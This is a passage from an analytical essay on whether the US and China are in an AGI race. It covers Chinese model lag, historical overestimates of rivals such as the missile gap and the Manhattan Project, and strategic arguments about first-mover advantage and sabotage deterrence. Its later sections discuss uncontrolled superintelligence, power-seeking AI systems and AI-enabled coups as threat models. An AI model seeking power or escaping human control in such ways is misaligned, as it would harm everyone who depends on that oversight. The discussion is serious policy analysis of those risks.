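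Chinese developers are not far behind in the models they release. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, were four months behind the frontier. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that two Chinese open models were four to seven months behind, but its estimate covered only cyber tasks. Graylin believes the gap between the best Chinese and American models was once 12 to 14 months and has shrunk to two or three.

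These figures measure different things. Epoch AI's figure covers open models from any country, although Chinese companies make many of the best ones, and it leaves out closed Chinese products such as ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. The British figure might not hold for mathematics or scientific research. Public comparisons also miss models that laboratories have built but not released. Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022, and a Chinese company could do the same. Chinese developers appear to be some months behind at what outsiders can test, but nobody outside the companies knows how their unreleased models compare.

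Popularity is a worse measure than test results. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, were Chinese. Graylin says recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as their American rivals, so customers may be choosing them because they are cheap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes", namely efficiency, adoption and integration with physical machines.

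The gap may change. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, describes open models consistently catching up with the frontier within months. It adds that the future depends on a contest between companies trying to protect their best capabilities and others trying to reproduce them more cheaply. If the companies protecting their capabilities start to win, the others will fall further behind. On that account, a four-month gap partly reflects how much the leaders let others copy, so it may not be the time China would need on its own.

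### The case that the race is a fiction

Ó hÉigeartaigh stated the sceptical view most fully in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), which has since appeared as a book chapter. He argues, in a passage Amadori and colleagues reproduce, that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost exclusively in the West. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that US-associated actors have constructed and promoted nearly all of the story.

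Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis is narrower than its title suggests. He accepts that the two countries compete in AI, and even finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep and extend its advantage indefinitely, but he denies that China is currently trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* takes a similar position. It notes that some people seem to believe a race has started, but expresses doubt that one is under way.

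One reply is that intentions can change quickly. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) described what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes", so its argument didn't require China to be racing at the time. Graylin, who rejects most of the race narrative, concedes that the Chinese state can direct private companies when it sees critical national interests at stake. The state has recently pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

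This is a serious reply, but a government can change its mind faster than it can build power stations and chip factories. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold. In that case the forecast would come true partly because Americans had acted on it, and it would be wrong to say China would have raced "whatever we do".

Another reply is that a close follower need not declare a race. The technology writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, judges that China is behind the United States "but not by years". If American laboratories achieve superintelligence, he expects Chinese ones to be well placed to follow closely. Letting others run the failed experiments first is a sensible strategy for a country short of chips, and it would not show up in a Five-Year Plan.

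Wang's point makes it harder to infer a modest threat from China's modest documents. A follower of this kind would have AGI soon after the United States did, which matters to anyone counting on a long American monopoly. But the point supports the build-first argument less than it seems to, because premise 1 is about what China would do if the United States held back. A country that relies on following would then have to develop AGI without an American lead. Anyone who fears that American restraint would let China build AGI first needs evidence of how fast China can go alone, and its success as a follower doesn't show that.

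Defenders can also point out, correctly, that official documents may not reveal a secret programme, so its absence from them is only weak evidence that none exists. But that absence is not evidence that one does exist. According to Transformer, Altman was already telling American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one of them later concluded that it was a sales pitch. It makes more sense to look for signs of a large programme that would be hard to hide.

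### Signs of a state sprint

A government trying to build AGI as fast as possible would need researchers, computing power, electricity and money in one place, and would probably want to keep rivals from learning what it had. Each of these leaves some trace:

| Sign | What observers have reported in China | How well outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers stop publishing | Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed papers with major releases (Graylin) | Well for famous scientists, badly for new graduates |
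| The state gathers computing power into one programme | No concerted move to do so (Transformer) | Large buildings and power lines are visible, but not what the chips inside are doing |
| A dedicated budget | No sign of a Manhattan-type investment (The Wire China); 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics (Amadori and colleagues) | Announced totals are public, but their division may not be |
| A rush to buy chips | Beijing requires approval for H200 purchases (Graylin) | Sellers know their legal sales; smuggling and domestic production are harder to count |
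| Limits on people and models | Reports of warnings to AI leaders not to visit the United States (Amadori and colleagues); continued release of open models (The Wire China) | Travel advice tends to leak, and anyone can see when open releases stop |

Of this evidence, the travel warnings most suggest a sprint. Officials reportedly feared that Americans might press the travellers for confidential information or detain them as bargaining chips. A state guarding an AGI programme would issue such warnings, but so would one worried about ordinary trade secrets and a hostile foreign power. The warnings would look much more serious if leading scientists also stopped publishing and companies that had released open models for years suddenly withheld them. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

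Chinese state media also still publish calls for caution. In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview, headlined "Better slow than sorry", in which Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued that safety should be the top priority. The newspaper noted that his views were not necessarily its own. One interview can't show what the leadership has decided, but a government preparing its public for an all-out race would be less likely to print it.

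Outsiders would probably notice a sprint that depended on enormous data centres, since these take a long time to build, but they might miss one that depended on better algorithms. Graylin says that neither the Chinese nor the American government had any significant idea of what DeepSeek had achieved before it became prominent in January 2025. DeepSeek was a private company that worked in the open and later published its methods. A small team that published nothing could get further before anybody noticed, although it would still need a lot of computing power if the American laboratories are right about how to reach AGI.

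The same list applies to the United States, where the evidence about the government is also mixed. Rendall and colleagues take the government's repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that it has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. But American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones and keep most of their best models closed. A congressional commission has recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, and Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An analyst in Beijing who followed Musk's rule of overestimating competitors would have good grounds for reporting that the Americans had already started racing.

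## Past races against rivals who were thought to be ahead

American leaders have acted on something like Musk's rule before, and declassified records now show how far they overestimated their rivals. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, brought two such cases into the debate about AGI. He argues that the scientists who built the atomic bomb and the analysts who feared a "missile gap" in the late 1950s sincerely but mistakenly believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy. He relies mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. The documents support much of his account, but some of his dates and details are wrong.

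### The atomic bomb

The American bomb project began with a reasonable fear of a German bomb. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium nucleus, and many of the physicists who shared the fear were Jewish refugees from Hitler. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilárd, warning that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might be interested in it. The letter asked for regular contact between the government and the physicists, and for help in finding money for experiments. This was much less than the Manhattan Project that Belfield says it called for. Roosevelt did not approve a serious programme until October 1941, after much prodding from Britain. The project cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year.

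Germany gave up the idea of a wartime bomb soon afterwards. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that he dropped the idea in 1942, after the physicists told him a bomb would take three or four years. Belfield attributes the decision to Hitler himself and dates it to June 1942. He adds that Germany was short of raw materials and labour, and that its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Some German physicists kept working towards a reactor, but they never had a programme comparable to the American one.

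The Allies could not be sure of this for another two years. In November 1944 the American intelligence mission Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the German work was still at an early stage. By then the Manhattan Project was less than a year from its first test.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team. In a recollection quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had doubted from the start that his presence was justified, but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, and he resigned and left before Christmas. Holdren wrote in *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

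Belfield quotes Ellsberg as saying that a threat of deportation kept Rotblat from revealing his reasons for leaving. That threat seems odd, because Rotblat had asked to go back to Britain. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, draws on Rotblat's own 1985 essay and describes a different kind of pressure. Officials showed James Chadwick, who led the British team, a thick dossier that made Rotblat out to be a spy, and Rotblat was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was going.

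Accounts also differ on his motive. The Independent links his decision to leave to a chance remark by an American general, who said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat dates this "disagreeable shock" to March 1944, about nine months before he left. The remark may well have shaken him, but the news about Germany better explains when he left.

Almost nobody else left, although everyone at Los Alamos had the information Rotblat acted on, as a reader named Pablo points out in a comment on Belfield's essay. In his 1985 essay, Rotblat wrote that the most common reason he had heard for staying was scientific curiosity. People wanted to know whether their calculations were right and put off any debate until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their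 careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work. Because he had to keep silent, his departure couldn't start an argument among those who did have scruples.

The effects of the mistake are much harder to establish. Belfield thinks it plausible that the fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by about ten years. He suggests that international control might have had better prospects if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. When a reader asked how anybody could have argued for delay during a total war, Belfield replied that Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had all considered the cost of a crash programme and decided against one. This shows that a government could decline a crash programme, but not that the United States would have waited until the mid-1950s once peace came.

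### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites. American intelligence agencies concluded in December that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. In *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, Parkinson and Potter (1975) treat this judgement as the beginning of the missile gap controversy.

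The "missile gap" was a forecast that the Soviet Union might have more working ICBMs than the United States at some point between 1960 and 1964. According to Licklider's *The Missile Gap Controversy* (1970), President Eisenhower's opponents argued that there would also be a "deterrence gap", meaning that the Soviet Union could destroy America's nuclear forces in a single massive attack. The administration generally accepted the forecast but denied that there would be a deterrence gap, because American forces were too numerous and varied. Licklider thinks the deterrence gap was the question that mattered, but it was never settled because the missile gap never appeared.

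The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, supplied some of the evidence for the missile gap. In February 1959 he announced the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Greg Thielmann, a former American diplomat, recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* how Khrushchev explained his boasting to his son. Khrushchev said the number of missiles wasn't so important as long as the Americans believed in Soviet power.

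Thielmann also describes a faulty comparison. Until January 1960, American forecasts generally gave the number of missiles the Soviet Union *could* build, and critics compared this with the number the United States *planned* to build. People make the same mistake when they estimate what a rival laboratory could achieve if it devoted all its chips to AGI, and then treat that estimate as a prediction.

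The services' disagreements about the numbers grew. The forecasts below are all for Soviet ICBM launchers ready in mid-1961. They come from Parkinson and Potter's history, a CIA official's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the estimate reprinted in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

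| | February 1960 | August 1960 | June 1961 | September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 185 | 200 | At least 120 | About 50 |
| CIA | 140–200 | 150 | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| Army and Navy | Low end of the CIA's range | 50 | No more than a few | 10–25 |

When analysts later went back over the whole Soviet programme, they put the true figure for mid-1961 at four.

Some evidence against the missile gap was available well before 1961. A panel of outside experts expected the Soviet Union to carry out 20 to 30 more test launches between November 1958 and July 1959. By August 1959 it had carried out only 15, and the panel concluded that the pace was "deliberate". Early in 1960 a working group examined about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have been deploying ICBMs and could confirm only one, the test range.

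Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, used American experience to estimate that a large Soviet missile deployment would require as many as 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. The lack of photographs was understandable, because American U-2 spy planes had not yet covered large areas of the country, but Inlow and his colleagues could not explain why there were no other signs of such an effort. The Air Force took the missing evidence to mean that the other agencies weren't looking hard enough.

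The next attempt to check failed on 1 May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected missile sites. The shootdown ended the flights over the Soviet Union. A careful analyst could therefore have doubted the missile gap by the spring of 1960 but could not have ruled it out.

Better information arrived in 1961. That spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, said the missile gap was a hoax, and satellite photographs taken in June and July showed what real missile sites looked like. *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* (Cabell, 1961), sent to the White House on 6 September, gave the CIA's assessment that the official range of 50 to 100 launchers was probably too high. According to the assessment, Soviet leaders had deliberately built only a few of their first ICBMs because the missile was extremely cumbersome, and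 had turned to developing a better one. The agencies formally cut the estimate to 10 to 25 on 21 September.

Belfield dates the decisive estimate to 7 June 1961, but the official range was then still 50 to 100 missiles. Following Ellsberg, he also says the estimate reported exactly four, a figure that neither the June nor the September estimate gave. According to *Promise and Power*, Shapley's (1993) biography of the defence secretary Robert McNamara, one classified estimate in early 1961 did put the number at four, but it was not the agreed view. Ellsberg's comparison with about 40 American ICBMs is sound, since a planning table drawn up for President Kennedy that September lists 42 at the end of the 1961 fiscal year.

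Ellsberg concluded from the new figures that Soviet leaders could not have been pursuing world conquest as Hitler had, because they had passed up the only period in which an ICBM force might have disarmed the United States. This is fair evidence against a plan for an early attack but weaker evidence about their long-term aims, since a government with aggressive aims might also have waited for a better missile. The September estimate was not reassuring overall, because it also confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe.

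### What happened after the correction

The American build-up continued. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which contains that planning table, McNamara estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 ICBM launchers. He still proposed raising the combined number of American ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569.

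McNamara gave reasons for building a large missile force even without a missile gap. He wanted the United States to be able to absorb a Soviet attack and then strike back at military targets while keeping enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities. He also worried about later years, since he expected the Soviet Union to have 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964. But he was confident that the United States would find out in time to expand its own programme if the Soviets built many more than that. His confidence weakened the case for building so many missiles in advance.

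Shapley reports that two White House advisers, Jerome Wiesner and Carl Kaysen, tried to persuade Kennedy that 400 missiles or fewer would be enough. McNamara answered that "a thousand Minutemen is the lowest I can go" and still get the plan through Congress. Shapley finds that the number of Minutemen, the Air Force's new ICBMs, seems to have had little to do with the size of the Soviet threat. Two years later, *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* still discussed a rise to 1,200 Minutemen by 1969. The government eventually settled on 1,000.

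Khrushchev's government did not try to keep up at first. In March 1963 American analysts had no evidence that it was trying to match the United States in intercontinental weapons, according to the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). A later estimate published by the US State Department put Soviet ICBM launchers at 205 to 235 in mid-1964, near the bottom of McNamara's forecast. By October 1972 American intelligence counted 1,527. This growth could be read as the missile gap arriving late or as a Soviet response to the American build-up, and Shapley cites some evidence for the second reading. A 1966 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that the build-up was the main military reason the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in 1961.

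Belfield goes too far in calling the largest nuclear explosion in history part of the Soviet Union's immediate response to a speech on American nuclear strength. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, gave the speech in October 1961, nine days before the explosion. Kennedy wanted the world to know that America was not as weak as he had claimed in his election campaign, and Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, describes him editing the speech line by line. Six weeks before the speech, Cabell's memorandum had already raised the possibility that the Soviet Union would test a bomb far larger than any before. The speech may have made relations worse, but Soviet leaders had reasons for the test that did not depend on it.

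Belfield also suggests that the missile gap brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by around five years. But the Air Force had already made the ICBM a high priority in March 1954, more than three years before the first Soviet satellite. Fear of a gap therefore can't explain why the United States developed the missiles, though it may explain why it built so many so quickly.

### Whether the Air Force lied

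Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has called the missile gap a lie that the Air Force told to justify building more nuclear weapons. The Air Force did stand to gain, since it would operate the new ICBMs and bombers. In the autumn of 1961 it was still arguing for 1,800 or more Minutemen. Its estimates were usually the highest, and it held out longest against the new evidence. According to Parkinson and Potter, it briefed senior officials from a list of suspected missile sites that the responsible committee had not seen, and the committee had to demand the details.

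The documents do not establish that the Air Force lied, because they do not show that it knew its estimates were false. In February 1960 its forecast for mid-1961 was within the range that the other agencies accepted, and the CIA's forecast that August was 150 missiles, which was also far too high. Air Force intelligence gave its high figures in top-secret estimates as well as in public, and it had an argument for them. It believed that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority and that American intelligence had not looked at large parts of the country. When better photographs arrived, it cut its figure for mid-1961 by more than half, though not by nearly enough.

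The low estimates also served the interests of the services that made them. Army and Navy intelligence came closest to the truth, but both services were competing with the Air Force for money. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. Their account is the CIA's own history, and the CIA was a party to the dispute, but the pattern is visible in the figures. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, argues that real uncertainty until late 1961 let Air Force generals argue for the worst case. Thielmann, who strongly criticizes the consequences, says it is difficult to reach firm conclusions about the Air Force's motives. The evidence of self-serving judgement is much stronger than the evidence of deliberate deceit.

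Kennedy's part is also unclear. Day notes that Kennedy knew something of the intelligence from July 1960, and he kept using the missile gap against the Republicans that autumn. But he could still find experts who believed in the gap.

### Four shorter cases

**The bomber gap.** In the mid-1950s, Air Force officers and their supporters expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States in long-range bombers. General Curtis LeMay, the head of America's bomber force, told Congress that the Soviet Union would be stronger from 1958 on and might therefore feel it should attack. Arms Control Wonk (2012) collects this and similar warnings. Belfield reports that American estimates ran into the hundreds when the Soviet Union had only 30 of its new M-4 bombers, and that it never built more than 93. During the same years, the American fleet grew to more than 2,500. By 1961, when the Soviet Union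 was supposed to be well ahead, the United States had 555 B-52s, and McNamara estimated that the Soviet Union had about 150 heavy bombers and tankers.

**Soviet biological weapons.** Here the Soviet Union was the one that misjudged its rival. President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. According to Belfield, Soviet leaders secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history at least partly because they believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat. Nixon had in fact closed the American programme, and this was public almost from the start, but Soviet leaders would have had to believe their main enemy's announcement. Belfield adds that the officials and institutions running the Soviet programme had an interest in its growth, so it is hard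 to separate mistaken fear from bureaucratic ambition.

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and handle ordinary language. Books and newspapers in the United States warned that Japan might take over the computer industry. American companies set up a joint research consortium, and in 1983 the Pentagon's research agency began its Strategic Computing programme, which it justified partly by the Japanese threat. The Japanese project was real, but it relied on specialised machines that ordinary computers soon overtook, and it ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals. Japan had published its plans from the beginning, but the Americans mistook an ambitious plan for a likely result. Their response did less obvious harm than in the military cases, since it mostly funded computer research.

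The naval scare of 1909 arose during a real race between Britain and Germany to build dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. H. H. Mulliner ran the Coventry Ordnance Works, which made naval guns and wanted more orders. He had been warning the British government since 1906 that the German arms maker Krupp was greatly expanding its capacity. In March 1909 the government told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by 1912, and after a public outcry it agreed to build eight more British ones instead of four. Germany had far fewer than 17 in 1912. Mulliner was right about Krupp's expansion, but the added capacity to make guns did not prove that Germany was secretly building more ships. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the larger programme in cabinet, later wrote that his figures had been right but that he had been wrong about the coming war.

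### Rivals who were closer than expected

The United States has also underestimated a rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than many American estimates had predicted. Belfield mentions one estimate that it would take a decade. He attributes the speed largely to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, so the American programme had helped its rival catch up.

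Some feared races were real. Belfield suggests that intelligence about the dreadnought programme may have been correct. This is possible even though the 1909 figures were mistaken, because a government can be right that a rival is building and wrong about how much. Similarly, Penkovsky called the missile gap a hoax but told his handlers that the Soviet Union would eventually have many ICBMs, and it did.

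In 1961 the United States discovered that it had more time than it had thought, but it used very little of that extra time. With AGI too, learning that a rival isn't rushing to build it would mean only that there was more time than the race narrative allows.

### Whether the cases prove a pattern

The most important objection to Belfield's essay came from a reader named Stefan, who pointed out that both main examples support the same lesson, while the essay mentions contrary cases briefly and leaves them out of its conclusions. He suggested collecting all the relevant cases to see whether people generally overestimate their rivals.

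Belfield accepted that his essay was inadequate as an argument for a general pattern. He had not defined the full set of cases or shown that his two were typical, and he admitted that critics could accuse him of choosing them by their outcome. He wanted to give machine learning researchers a cautionary tale to remember if someone asked them to join a crash programme. He meant to show that such a mistake had happened, not that it was the most likely result.

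That is a reasonable defence of a warning, but it limits what anyone can infer about AGI. We cannot infer from two exaggerated threats how likely a new threat is to be exaggerated. The additional cases do not settle this either, because people interested in false alarms tend to collect them.

No systematic count of these errors appears to exist. In 2022 Belfield called the question open and hoped that someone would research it, perhaps starting with the Second World War and the postwar United States. A useful count would first have to list occasions when a government or company believed that a rival was close or ahead, and only then look at how each one turned out. It would also need separate entries for errors about a rival's intentions, present strength and future speed, since the missile gap involved all three. And it would have to include the less dramatic cases in which officials correctly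 decided that there was no race.

Belfield gives reasons to expect more overestimates than underestimates: paranoia, aversion to risk, and the money that military institutions can win by stressing a threat. But national pride and a rival's success in hiding its work can cause underestimates. Without a count of cases, nobody knows which error is more common.

Another reader, Christian, objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight. In 1939 a German bomb was a serious possibility, and a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons might have been catastrophic. Even a modest chance of that outcome could justify an expensive programme. Christian thought the atomic scientists and American leaders had made the right decision given what they knew. Belfield largely agreed, and his essay had already called the scientists "arguably right, ex ante" (on the evidence available beforehand). He told Christian that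 American actions in 1939–42 and around 1957–59 were defensible.

Someone who wants to build AGI first today can use the same defence, but it works fully only if their own programme is safe enough. Scientists who joined the Manhattan Project could reasonably think that an American bomb would protect them from a German one. People building an AGI that they might not be able to control have no such assurance, so a small chance that a rival is ahead is a weaker reason to race.

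The defence also covers only the decision made at the time. In his reply to Christian, Belfield found it striking that better information in 1944 and 1961 stopped neither build-up. He thinks anyone considering a crash programme for AGI should first be highly confident that a rival has one. That may be too strict if a rival could hide its work until it was too late to respond. Another reader drew the more modest lesson that people who join a race should keep checking whether their rival is still racing. At Los Alamos, Rotblat was the one who left after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb project.

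## What the first to build AGI would gain

Premise 2 of the build-first argument holds that whoever builds AGI first will largely determine how things turn out. In this view, AGI would differ from the atomic bomb, because the United States' four-year monopoly on the bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. In the strongest version of the premise, the winner gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz quotes a definition of this as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination".

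That is a very high bar. Mateusz points out that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he counts all three wars as failures. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where at most a few hundred people live with Stone Age technology. The islanders have responded violently to outsiders' attempts at contact. The comparison is weak, because nobody has much to gain by conquering the island and a ruthless state easily could. But domination depends on what the stronger side is willing to do as well as on its technology.

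### From a small lead to a decisive one

No developer has anything like this advantage today, so the argument depends on an intelligence explosion widening a small lead. The leader would then either disarm its rivals or outgrow them until they could no longer resist.

This works only if each improvement in AI doesn't make the next one much harder to find. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Better algorithms might escape this pattern, but only if the search for them doesn't have diminishing returns too.

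The leader also has to keep its discoveries secret. On an influential five-level security scale, only the highest level would protect a company from a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies at level two or three and says they are very unlikely to reach level four or five through quick fixes. But a state that stole a model would still need the skill to use and improve it.

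The winner would also have to turn better AI into military power. To outgrow a rival, it would need factories and weapons as well as ideas. In a 2023 article cited in *Against racing to AGI*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied earlier technologies with many uses and concluded that a country is unlikely to turn AI into military dominance quickly. Disarming a nuclear power would mean finding and destroying its submarines and mobile launchers, or building a missile defence that stopped every missile. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence were behind them. Rendall and colleagues report his view but doubt that anyone can judge the matter. They suggest that people who speculate about it may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. If so, nobody should be confident either way about whether the winner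 could disarm its rivals.

### How long leads last

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests of language models into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

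The count is of models, so it may include cases in which a company overtook its own earlier model. National leads have lasted longer. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

These figures come from a period when people still led most AI research. A short lead could matter much more once AI does most of it. Suppose a leader is seven weeks ahead when its systems become good enough to speed up its research tenfold. By the time the rival reaches the same point seven weeks later, the leader has done 70 weeks' worth of research at the old pace. The rival is still only seven weeks behind, but the gap in capability is ten times as large as it was. If research keeps accelerating, the capability gap keeps growing even though the rival stays seven weeks behind.

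Whether the larger gap is decisive depends on what the leader can do in seven weeks. It could write a great deal of software, perhaps including software for breaking into the rival's data centres, but it could hardly build a new navy. If the rival stole the leader's model, much of the gap could close almost at once.

*Against racing to AGI* describes the same uncertainty in terms of levels of capability. An AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 even if no AI could dominate another just one level below it. The record of short leads is good evidence that no company will be far ahead when AI begins to do most AI research, but it is little help in predicting how many levels would separate the companies a few months later.

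### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if the first state to build superintelligence would gain as much as supporters of racing believe, a race to build it would be extremely dangerous for the countries taking part. They adopt two assumptions from the case for racing without defending either. The first is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean and care most about their own survival.

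The assumption that AGI would bring a decisive military advantage depends on a sudden leap in AI capability, large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up with the leader or stop it long before it became unbeatable.

A nuclear-armed rival that understood this would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres before the project was complete, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this:

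- Its rivals might not realise what was coming. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- It might hide the project. But rivals could monitor its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals might hold off because they thought they could win. But that would mean a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

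Spying makes the problem worse. If rivals can steal the research, they keep up. If they can't, they have more reason to attack.

The same assumptions make losing control of the system both more harmful and more likely. A system that could defeat the armed forces of other great powers would also threaten the country that built it. And the sudden leap would leave researchers very little time to develop new methods of control when the old ones stopped working.

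Even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers would be dangerous, and a project meant to protect liberal democracy could end it. The few people in charge of the system, whether in a company or in the security services, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed.

This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both assumptions, but it overlooks a possible reason to race. A government might race while its rivals are unaware because it expects them to become aware later and hopes to finish first. Aschenbrenner's discussion of what would happen "if and when" China mobilises fits this reasoning, and Beijing's present behaviour gives it some support. The plan would depend on rivals staying unaware while the United States ran one of the largest projects in its history.

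### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect rivals to act before a leader can win, but they think this could create stability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect others to sabotage its project. They might start covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike the data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter governments from making the bid.

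Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, two of the paper's three authors, have not usually opposed competition. Mateusz recalls that Wang, an AI entrepreneur, said in 2023 that the United States had to "move fastest on the technology", and that Schmidt complained in 2021 that regulation was not stopping China. But their paper implies that a leader is least secure when it is about to win.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM deserves study but probably wouldn't last. Progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on a few large data centres, so sabotage could delay superintelligence but probably couldn't prevent it for good. Governments would also have to agree that the danger was real, and one of them might not recognise it. If data centres became too well defended to hack, missiles would be the only way left to sabotage them.

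Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would attack while superintelligence remains a theoretical possibility. They think politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they think clear signs of an intelligence explosion could change this, noting that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, maintain that no superpower would remain passive while a rival's lead became insurmountable. Both views could be right at different times, since governments might ignore the danger for years and then become alarmed near the end of the race, when there was least time to talk.

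The October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues also describes how a race could lead to war even if it gave no one a decisive advantage. Officials can't count AI capabilities the way they count planes and missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make them quick to fire. The race would also add to tensions over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. A race could therefore lead to war even without the sudden leap that Katzke and Futerman describe.

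### If nobody controls the winner

A race could also end without a human winner. Rendall and colleagues write that a decisive advantage might replace today's independent states with a hierarchy, and that a superintelligence beyond human control could end up on top. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. Such systems might fail to gain power, so the survey does not measure how likely a superintelligence is to end up on top.

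The possibility that nobody controls AGI matters even to a purely selfish country, because it gains nothing from an AGI that obeys nobody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country scores the outcomes as 100 if it controls AGI, 70 if both sides hold back, 20 if its rival controls AGI and 0 if AGI is built but nobody controls it. Suppose also that if both sides race, each is equally likely to finish first.

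The table gives our average score in each situation. The number before each arrow is the score if the winner always keeps control of its AGI. The number after the arrow is the score if a country racing alone keeps control 60 per cent of the time, but the winner keeps control only 40 per cent of the time when both race, because they hurry more.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 70 → 70 | 20 → 12 |
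| **We race** | 100 → 60 | 60 → 24 |

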